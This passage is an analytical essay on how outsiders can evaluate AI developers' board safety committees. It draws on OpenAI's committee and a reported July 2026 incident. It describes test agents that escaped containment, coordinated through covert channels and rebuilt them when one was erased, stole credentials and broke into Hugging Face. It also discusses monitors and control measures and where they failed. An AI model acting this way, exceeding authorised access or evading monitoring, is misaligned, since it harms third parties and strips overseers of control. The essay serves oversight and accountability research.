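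Finally, reviewers should make predictions that someone can score. "Highly effective" can't be wrong in any definite way, but a reviewer could state the chance that a regulator will take formal action against the company within two years. The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of such forecasts:

Brier score = average of (forecast − result)²

The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose regulators act against five of 50 companies. A reviewer who gave every company a 10 per cent chance of regulatory action scores 0.090. A second reviewer gave ten companies a 30 per cent chance and the other 40 a 5 per cent chance. If regulators acted against three of the ten and two of the 40, the second reviewer scores 0.080. The improvement is small and could be luck,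 but over several hundred reviews it would become clear whether the reviewer could tell boards apart. A company that reads its forecast may also change what it does, so the reviewer should give the forecast to a third party and keep it from the board until the two-year forecast period ends.

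## Safety committees at AI developers and their public record

Safety committees at AI developers, like the one at the chemical company, learn about danger mainly from managers. They are also very new, so outsiders have few results to compare with their claims. The fullest public record covers one incident in July 2026 and one committee, at OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT.

### The White House Accord

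On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The signatories of the White House AI accord promised four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its own models during training and use, particularly for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it independently. Fourth, each company will "designate an independent committee of the board of directors" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The committee will oversee the internal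 teams and the auditors, receive their reports, and make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

An outsider could test most of this. A press release could show whether a company has designated a committee, which is a question of structure. Whether reports reach the committee is a question of process. The promise to fix problems comes closest to a result, because someone with the auditor's findings could count how many the company had fixed by an agreed date. But the clause sets no dates, and it leaves "independent" undefined, so a director who runs one of the company's large customers might qualify. Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) adds that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will meet to work out standards.

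The committee is also the only layer that nobody else checks. The internal team and the outside auditor both assess the company's controls and report to the committee, but neither is responsible for checking whether the committee reads the reports or acts on them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," which is a fair summary at least for the committees.

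The accord may still do some good. Directors who have received an auditor's written findings can't easily claim later that they didn't know. The signatories also accept that it may make sense to write the steps into law as the technology develops. But once all six companies have a committee, nobody will be able to tell from that which of them are careful. The same thing happened with English hospitals' safety subcommittees when every board had one.

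### What the companies had documented before

Many AI developers publish a safety framework describing how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies, including all six signatories, on 65 criteria. These frameworks predate the accord, so the scores provide a baseline. Two of the criteria were whether a risk committee of the board oversees safety and whether any body outside the board does. The last column combines all the governance criteria.

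| Company | Board risk committee | Oversight body outside the board | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 49% |
| Nvidia | 10% or less | 0% | 23% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 0% | 16% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 12% |

Only OpenAI had clearly documented the kind of committee that all six companies later promised. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. The companies may have had arrangements they did not describe, and they may have changed their arrangements since. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the policy on which its scores were based.

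Under that earlier policy, Anthropic's whole board approved changes to the policy and received reports on what new models could do and how the company would make them safe. The company sent the same reports to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and consulted it on changes to the policy. It also sent the Trust its decision to release a model, with the reasons, before the release. This gave people outside the board a chance to object in time, although a right to see and comment is weaker than a right to refuse. The Trust is not a committee of the board, so it would not by itself satisfy the accord.

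A committee with strong powers may still lack good information. OpenAI's framework scored 90 per cent for its committee but zero for internal audit. It scored 25 per cent for encouraging staff to speak up, because it mentioned a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate. Anthropic scored 90 per cent for speaking up. Its staff could report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, and the company promised a way for complaints about the executive in charge of that policy to reach the directors. Such reports are one of the few ways for directors to hear bad news without it passing through managers. All 12 companies scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, which matters for any committee that relies on those findings.

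### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's safety committee began by making recommendations to the company's board. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes one of its first tasks, a 90-day review of the company's safety and security. After the review, in September 2024, OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, who directed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The company's leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed any safety concerns.

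Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports testimony from Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis was not a neutral witness, because the trial concerned Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and she works for one of Musk's companies and has children with him. The episode also predates the safety committee, but regular briefings ought to prevent this kind of failure.

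The committee's position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter, which develops the AI models. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the restructuring proceed after securing 20 commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, lists them. Several concern the committee:

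- It belongs to the foundation and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require the company to reduce risks, and can halt the release of a model.
- Its chair sits only on the foundation's board but may observe meetings of the company's board.
- The company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone, not shareholders' financial interests.

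These terms are stronger than those of the 2024 arrangement. A board can usually withdraw powers it has given to its own committee, but OpenAI would now presumably have to answer to two attorneys general. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as "safety and security", and the foundation's board has not published its resolution on the committee's scope. The committee's powers clearly cover the release of a new model, though starting a training run or testing how well a model can hack might not need its approval.

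Nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board in early September 2026. Directors who sit on both boards oversee decisions they are partly responsible for. On 9 September the foundation appointed an eleventh director, Paul Christiano, who also joined the committee. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

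Christiano's appointment met a commitment to have a second director who serves only the foundation. It also gave the committee another member who can question the company's technical claims. If the three other members from 2024 still serve, the committee has five members, three of whom also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain adds that D'Angelo's company is a major OpenAI customer.

The coalition found no public evidence that the foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said at the trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization". The coalition sees this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't regard the foundation as an overseer. Taylor may instead have been explaining why the foundation doesn't employ safety researchers, in response to a question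 about whether it did. Either way, directors with other jobs and no staff would struggle to investigate anything managers had not already written up for them.

### Two formal requests for delay

Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 is the best public evidence that the committee has used its powers. Not For Private Gain quotes it from the trial transcript: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back.

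This is still a chair's account of his own committee, but it is much better evidence than a high score on a questionnaire because he gave a specific number in court that minutes or emails could disprove. However, the public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about.

The number of releases the committee reviewed is also missing, and knowing it could reverse the conclusion drawn from the testimony. Suppose a demanding committee formally delays one release in five and a lenient one delays one in twenty. If OpenAI's committee had reviewed ten releases, exactly two delays would be about four times as likely from a demanding committee as from a lenient one. If it had reviewed 40 releases, exactly two delays would be about 43 times as likely from a lenient committee.

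The lack of pushback is equally hard to interpret. The company may respect the committee's authority, or the requests may have been easy to accept. Accepting a two-day delay to a minor release would not show that the company would accept a more disruptive one. The best evidence would be a case in which the committee insisted on a delay that managers strongly opposed.

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "compliant" with the commitment that the committee may halt releases, based on Kolter's testimony. The outside critic's rating therefore rests on a self-report. The coalition's most common verdict, on eight of the 20 commitments, is "presumed compliant", which mostly means it had seen no sign of a breach. That is weak evidence of compliance where the relevant records are private.

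Outsiders can see some delays, but not who caused them. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The article attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers and does not mention the safety committee. Perhaps the researchers stopped the release before the committee needed to, as a good committee would want. The committee may also have pressed for the delay, or played no part.

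### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack. They stole some of Hugging Face's internal credentials and copied several private code repositories.

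Not For Private Gain compiled the following dates from OpenAI's statements, a conference talk by its researchers and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents begin exchanging messages on an internal board. A team notices agents communicating as early as May but does not understand the significance. |
| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to the evaluation but advise that stopping it "was not required". |
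| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then patches. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| Weekend of 11 July | Agents attack Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish their own investigation. |

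OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The company has called the incident a potential "warning shot" about losing control of AI, and has acknowledged that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". In August it announced new safeguards, slowed its training of new models and said it would update its safety framework.

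Not For Private Gain infers that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. The dates partly support this, since staff had connected the suspicious activity with the evaluation two weeks before the attack. But hindsight makes each warning look clearer than it did at the time. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts the responders saw. If they had looked into hundreds of harmless ones, the mistake would be easier to understand. One employee said "related incidents have been happening for a while". That may mean staff had grown used to harmless oddities, or that they had already had several chances to recognise a serious problem.

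The resumption of the evaluations on 7 July is harder to excuse. By then, agents had behaved suspiciously and crashed a server, and OpenAI had to deliberately choose to start again. A safety committee could reasonably expect to hear about such a decision.

### When the committee knew

OpenAI has not said when the committee first heard about any of this. Not For Private Gain says it is unclear whether the committee played any role in the events, or whether anyone had told it about earlier failures to contain the agents. The only firm date is 21 July, when OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee the investigation, so the committee presumably knew by then.

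A single dated message could show whether the committee first heard of the problem on 27 June or on 21 July. If it heard on 21 July, 70 days had passed since the agents began exchanging messages, 24 since responders linked the activity to the evaluation, and 14 since the evaluations resumed. In that case the committee was not told in time, and the remedy would be to change what managers have to report. If it heard on 27 June, it had ten days to object before the evaluations resumed, and it either agreed to the restart or did nothing to stop it. That would be a failure of judgement, which faster reporting would not fix.

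Kolter's testimony doesn't show whether the committee oversaw testing well. He was talking about releases, and he testified on the day the messages are thought to have begun. The agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, before there was any release for the committee to delay. The attack doesn't contradict his testimony, since a committee can be strict about releases and hear almost nothing about tests. The committee's mandate covers safety practices in both "model development and deployment", so testing was within its oversight, whether or not it had a right to approve each test.

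The incident also shows a weakness in the testable item suggested earlier, "We are told of any serious incident within 48 hours." Nobody at OpenAI seems to have classed the activity in May and June as a serious incident. A committee could therefore have a perfect record on that item and still hear nothing until agents had broken into another company. OpenAI's committee would also have needed to hear about warnings that staff had looked into and dismissed.

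The company's first annual report on its mission could answer some of these questions. The 2025 agreements require a report at least once a year, but none had appeared when Not For Private Gain published its analysis in early September 2026. The first was due soon because the restructuring had finished the previous October. The coalition wants the report to explain how the committee learned of incidents, what it did about them and what resources it has. Even a full answer would be a self-assessment, because the company writes the report for the stated purpose of demonstrating progress, but others could check any dates it contained.

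Investigators are better placed to find out when the committee knew. The OpenAI Report Card, a critical scorecard published about a year after the agreements, reports that the California attorney general's office is investigating the incident. On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, served legal demands for safety documents on OpenAI and Anthropic. The committee's papers and messages would show when it knew, though investigators may not publish them.

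### What the scorecards measure

Several organisations outside the industry grade AI developers on safety, but they mostly work from published documents and conduct that anyone can see.

Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33 per cent, while the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The researchers gave firm commitments more credit than phrases such as "we may consider", and they published the reasons for every score, so readers can check them. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. This is a possible conflict of interest, which they disclose.

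A safety framework may not describe what a company does. A score based on the framework will be too low for a company with good practices and a thin document, and too high for one that makes detailed promises and ignores them. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and risks, after committing to share evaluation results.

OpenAI scored 90 per cent for describing its board committee, but the committee first heard about the July incident from the news, so a high score can reveal little about how a committee works in practice. The score comes from a framework last updated in April 2025, before the committee moved to the foundation and gained its contractual powers. Not For Private Gain points out that 17 months later the framework still did not mention the committee's power to require safety measures.

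Other scorecards cover more than documents and rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta only 5. The AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six areas, also put Google DeepMind ahead. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Stelling and colleagues explain that the other scorecards count things such as published safety research, whereas theirs counts commitments. That explanation is reasonable, but an investor who wants to know which company is safer will get different answers from different scorecards.

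The Report Card concentrates on OpenAI's conduct since the agreements. It finds that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not the intent, because nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. It also criticises OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams over about two years and says the company removed safety from its mission as part of the restructuring. But Not For Private Gain, which is also critical of OpenAI, rates the company compliant with the commitment to leave the mission unchanged. Since these two critics disagree about a published sentence, they are likely to disagree more about how well a committee works in private.

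The Report Card also cites the Hugging Face incident as evidence for its verdict on safety, so nobody can use the incident to test that verdict.

Stelling and colleagues mostly scored frameworks from before the summer of 2026, so their scores can at least be compared with that summer's incidents. Not For Private Gain reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. The three companies ranked first, second and fourth of the 12 scored. If the incidents had happened at three companies chosen at random, the chance of all three being in the top four would be about 1 in 55.

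The companies with the most capable models have had more reason to write detailed frameworks, and they probably also run more tests in which agents could break into systems. They may also be better at noticing incidents or more willing to disclose them. These differences could explain the pattern, so it doesn't show that good frameworks cause break-ins. The comparison was also chosen after the incidents were known, so the 1 in 55 figure overstates how surprising the pattern is.

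A fair test would count incidents per thousand risky tests and define an incident the same way at every company. Even then, with only 12 companies, a correlation between scores and incident rates would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. Stelling and colleagues did not attempt such a test. They write that better frameworks could make AI substantially safer, assuming that higher-quality frameworks are associated with lower risk. An investor or regulator using the scores most needs to know whether that assumption is true.

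## How to evaluate an AI developer's safety committee from outside

To find out whether a safety committee hears about danger in time and does anything useful about it, an evaluator has to compare the committee's own account with dated records of particular incidents and decisions. A published framework can't show either of these things.

The seven steps below combine methods from hospital inspection, board research, forecasting, and outside assessors' previous work at AI developers. Nobody seems to have published the whole sequence as a test of a safety committee. Most of the examples concern OpenAI, because more is public about its committee than about any other.

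### 1. Turn the mandate into testable claims

OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) agreed on the powers of OpenAI's safety committee in a signed memorandum. Not For Private Gain quotes the committee's central duty as "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the company. Hardly any evidence could show that a committee had failed to do this, since even one that read a single summary a year would be reviewing something. Under the attorneys general's definition, according to an earlier update by Not For Private Gain, anything the committee's members do or decide counts as a safety and security issue. This definition doesn't help much either, because it covers whatever the committee takes up but leaves open what managers have to bring to it.

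The evaluator therefore rewrites each power or duty as a claim that a record could disprove.

| Power or duty | Testable claim | Record that could disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversees safety in developing models | Managers tell every member within 48 hours of staff first suspecting that a model has left its test environment | Staff messages and the dated notice to members |
| Approves actions on safety and security | No training run or release on an agreed list began before the committee approved it | Computing logs, release dates and minutes |
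| Can require the company to reduce risks | The company completed each required measure by the committee's deadline | Engineering records, which an outsider checks |
| Chair may observe the company's board meetings | The chair received the same safety papers as the directors, on the same day | Distribution lists |
| Company provides reasonable resources | The committee had two full-time staff who did not report to the company's managers | Payroll and job descriptions |

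The numbers in the middle column are choices, and the committee may reasonably object to some of them, but it should do so before anyone looks at the results. Time in the first claim is measured from suspicion because, in the months before the Hugging Face attack, staff noticed warning signs without recognising a serious incident.

Outsiders can test a few commitments as written. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, within one year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. Because the requirement includes a number and a deadline, anyone could check whether OpenAI met it on time. OpenAI met it about seven weeks early by appointing Paul Christiano.

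### 2. Collect the committee's self-rating and seal it

Each committee member should answer separately, with numbers where possible. The evaluator can ask what share of last year's serious incidents the member heard about within 48 hours, how many releases the committee reviewed, and how many it delayed. With only four or five members answering, the evaluator should keep every answer instead of averaging them. The managers who report to the committee should answer the same questions. If the chair believes the committee heard of every incident in time and the head of safety thinks it heard of about half, the evaluator should investigate that discrepancy first.

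The evaluator then deposits a file of the answers with someone neither side controls, such as a regulator, and publishes a *hash* of the file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one answer would produce a different code. A short questionnaire has few possible sets of answers, so someone could work out the answers by trying them all. The evaluator prevents this by adding a long random number to the file before calculating the hash.

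The evaluator has to do all of this before starting to compile incidents. To limit the halo effect, the evaluator can also ask members about the coming year and check their answers twelve months later.

### 3. Build a list of incidents from sources the committee doesn't control

The company's own log won't include any incident that staff haven't recognised, so the evaluator needs several sources that are likely to have different gaps.

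Affected parties are among the best sources of independent evidence. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. An evaluator relying on OpenAI's records from that week would have missed the most serious incident of the summer. Evaluators can ask companies that host code, data or computing power whether a developer's agents have entered their systems.

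Regulators and courts can obtain information that companies don't volunteer. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack and related incidents. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

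An evaluator needs more than a total, because nobody can trace an incident without its date and details. California also alleges that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the 80 cases. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the state's complaint that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to. If the state's account is right, an evaluator without legal powers will probably get even less unless the company cooperates.

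Developers have often revealed incidents weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. On 16 September OpenAI published a disclosure framework that favours openness even when an incident's significance is uncertain, which should shorten these delays. An evaluator should still keep each year's list open for perhaps six months after the year ends.

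Confidential interviews can reveal warnings that staff raised and others dismissed. The evaluator should draw names at random from the safety, security and research teams, and interview enough people that managers can't work out who said what. Recent firings at OpenAI may make other staff less willing to talk, whether or not the firings were justified. According to the blog thezvi, the company dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

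The evaluator can compare the company's incident log with a list from outside sources to estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose the log has 40 incidents, the outside list has 20, and 16 appear on both. The log captured 16 of the 20 outside incidents, or 80 per cent, so the true total is probably about 40/0.8 = 50. The two lists together contain 44, which leaves about six that are on neither. The real number is likely to be higher, because conspicuous incidents tend to end up on both lists.

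### 4. Trace each incident

For each incident, the evaluator looks for five dates. The table shows them for three invented incidents.

| | Incident A | Incident B | Incident C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff first suspect a problem | 3 March | 10 April | 2 May |
| Someone tells the committee | 4 March | 29 April | 3 May |
| Committee decides | 6 March, pause testing | 30 April, pause testing | 20 May, no action |
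| Company reports a fix | 12 March | 5 May | None |
| Same weakness appears again | No | No | 1 June |

The committee handled incident A promptly. In incident B it acted within a day, but managers had taken 19 days to tell it, so the company needs to change its reporting. In incident C the committee heard the next day but did nothing for 17 days, so faster reporting wouldn't have helped. A simple count of incidents wouldn't show these differences.

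The last row matters because companies tend to announce fixes before anyone knows whether they work. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI erased the message board its agents had been using in early July, and that the agents found another way to communicate three days later. Someone other than the team that made a fix should test it, and test it again some months later.

Suppose an evaluator traces 20 incidents and finds that 14 reached the committee within 48 hours. The rate is 70 per cent. For a sample this small, Wilson's formula gives a better confidence interval than adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors:

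(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.7, n is 20 and z is 1.96, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent. If the 20 incidents are all that happened that year, the 70 per cent figure is exact. The interval describes how reliable the company's reporting is in general, and so how well it might report incidents next year.

The interval is wide, but it can still rule out some claims. Suppose the members said in their sealed answers that 95 per cent of incidents reach them in time. If that were the true rate, the chance of six or more late reports in 20 would be about 1 in 3,000, so the evaluator can reject the claim. The same data can't show whether the true rate is closer to 50 per cent or 80 per cent.

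Two complications are likely in practice. If no record survives for two of the six late cases, the evaluator should report a rate between 70 and 80 per cent instead of guessing. If one careless team was responsible for most of the late reports, the incidents aren't independent and the interval is too narrow.

### 5. Review a random sample of decisions, approvals included

Incidents mostly reveal what went wrong, so an evaluator also needs to look at ordinary decisions. These include approvals and decisions to do nothing, which probably outnumber the delays a chair remembers in court. The evaluator obtains a complete list of the year's decisions and randomly samples from it, as the Healthcare Commission did with hospitals.

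Two experts then review each decision separately. They see only the papers the committee had on the day, without the model's name, the date or what happened next, and write down what they would have decided. Hiding the outcome limits the effect of hindsight. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that California calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI chose to test its models, but the state formed that view after the attack. To measure how much hindsight matters, the evaluator could tell half the reviewers the outcome and compare their verdicts with the others'.

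After the reviewers have recorded their decisions, the evaluator shows them any facts that staff knew at the time but the papers omitted. If a reviewer approved the release on the papers but would refuse it on the full facts, the fault lies mainly with whoever wrote the papers. If the reviewer refused it on the papers alone, the committee has more to explain.

Blinding works badly for famous cases because any expert will recognise them, so they belong in the incident tracing, not in this sample. Experts also disagree, as the 43 American ethics committees did when they reviewed the same study, so the evaluator should report how often the two reviewers agreed with each other before reporting how often they agreed with the committee. If 30 approvals all look reasonable, up to about 10 per cent of approvals could still be mistakes, by the rule of three.

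### 6. Have the committee forecast, then score it

Before deciding on a release, each committee member privately states the probability of several events if the release goes ahead, such as an outside tester getting past one of the model's main safeguards within a month. The forecasts go to the same neutral party as the sealed self-rating. Someone outside the company must record whether the events happened, because the committee could otherwise improve its score by not looking for them.

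The Brier score suits this purpose because members can't improve their expected score by shading their answers. If a member believes the probability is p but states q, the score they should expect is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part doesn't depend on what they say, and the second is smallest, at zero, when they say what they believe.

Suppose the committee gives a 5 per cent chance to each of five events, and one of them happens. Its score is (4 × 0.05² + 0.95²)/5, or about 0.18, where lower is better. It would have scored 0.16 if it had given each event a 20 per cent chance, so it was overconfident on this record.

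The comparison is slightly unfair, because the evaluator observed the 20 per cent rate afterwards. A fairer benchmark is the rate for earlier releases, or the managers' own forecasts. Five forecasts are also too few to judge anyone. Even if 5 per cent was the right forecast each time, there would be about a 23 per cent chance that at least one of five independent events happened. With 50 such forecasts, the chance of ten or more events would be less than one in a thousand, so the committee could not plausibly blame bad luck for that result.

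Scoring forecasts misses the committee's most important work. If the committee refuses a release, nobody learns whether its forecast was right. Catastrophes are also too rare for forecasts of them to be scored, so a good record of forecasting bypassed safeguards is only indirect evidence that a committee judges worse dangers well.

### 7. Publish the findings, with what nobody could see

The evaluator publishes the sealed answers beside the traced incidents, the reviewers' verdicts and the scores. A separate list should show each record the evaluator asked for, whether they received it, and which conclusions depend on it. That way, a committee that withholds its minutes gets no credit just because the evaluator found no evidence of problems.

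Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests AI models for deception, has negotiated terms at OpenAI that offer a partial example to follow. Its reports will include the questions it couldn't assess, as thezvi recounts, and it may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But an evaluator who learns of an open security hole should hold back the details until the company has fixed it and someone else has checked the fix.

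### What outside assessors have been allowed to do

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, have come closest to working inside a developer in this way. They ran a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. CNA reports that each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the premises.

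Researchers from METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in the monitoring of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. They had also examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose anything it redacted. A reader of the summary therefore can't tell whether the missing material was a trade secret or the most important finding. The researchers expected more openness in future.

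The same two groups investigated the Hugging Face attack with even less time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says that three researchers spent six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) An evaluator who overlooks one message while tracing an incident can be wrong by weeks about when the committee learned of it. AI agents could search for such messages, but a person should check any date that decides a result.

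On 16 November, OpenAI announced that it had signed agreements with four organisations for *embedded assessments*, in which outside assessors have access to a developer's internal systems and staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presented them as supporting its commitments under the White House accord.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
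|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on internal-only models |
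| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

The four examine models, tests and safeguards, but none covers the safety committee, and thezvi observes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's second study, planned for about eight weeks in early 2027, comes closest to covering the committee because it would include information on how test results inform release decisions. That information could show whether a worrying result reached the people who could stop a release.

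The limits on access would also make it hard to trace an incident. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can talk only to staff OpenAI has authorised, although it may suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

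Critics compare these terms with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal chat. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries the interview, also quotes Tomek Korbak, one of the fired researchers, who called the September promise an "overpromise" that the company wants to "quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

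The critics are right that employees can see more than this. The most serious gap for tracing incidents is the missing chat, where staff probably voice their first suspicions long before anyone writes to the committee. Chat matters less for studying how a model behaves in one training run, so the terms may be adequate for some of the work the four have agreed to do.

Anthropic pledged embedded evaluators with employee-level access before Altman made his promise. Anthropic's earlier safety policy also committed it to commission a review, about once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. Such a review would come closer to testing a committee than a study of models does, because an outsider could check whether the people named in the policy received the reports it promised them. It would not show whether those people made good decisions.

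### OpenAI's replay of the July incident

OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity of the July incident. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today.

The company ran this test on itself, using the incident that had prompted it to expand the system. Engineers who know what an attack looked like can build a monitor that catches it, but that monitor may miss a different attack. The reported result also doesn't include a false alarm rate. If the system raises 50 alerts a day, staff may dismiss the one that flags a real attack.

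The alert is also only the first date in the tracing table. The responders who looked into suspicious activity in June saw no need to stop the evaluation. A faster alert would have changed nothing if the people who received it had reached the same conclusion, and the replay couldn't test what they would have decided or whether anyone would have told the committee.

A later incident is better evidence, because nobody had designed the monitoring system around it. In September a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. OpenAI says its monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Containment had failed again, but detection seems to have worked. An outside evaluator could go further by staging escapes without warning the monitoring team and recording when the committee hears of each.

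### What published proposals and the law would add

In October 2026 METR published a proposal for assessing the worst plausible behaviour of a developer's AI agents. Ideally, assessors would have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as an example. OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment it agreed to is narrower than METR's proposal.

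METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows another useful format. Several developers gave METR access to internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then a single public report after the developers approved which private information it could disclose. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly. A safety committee oversees a company over time, so its record would fit naturally into such a report.

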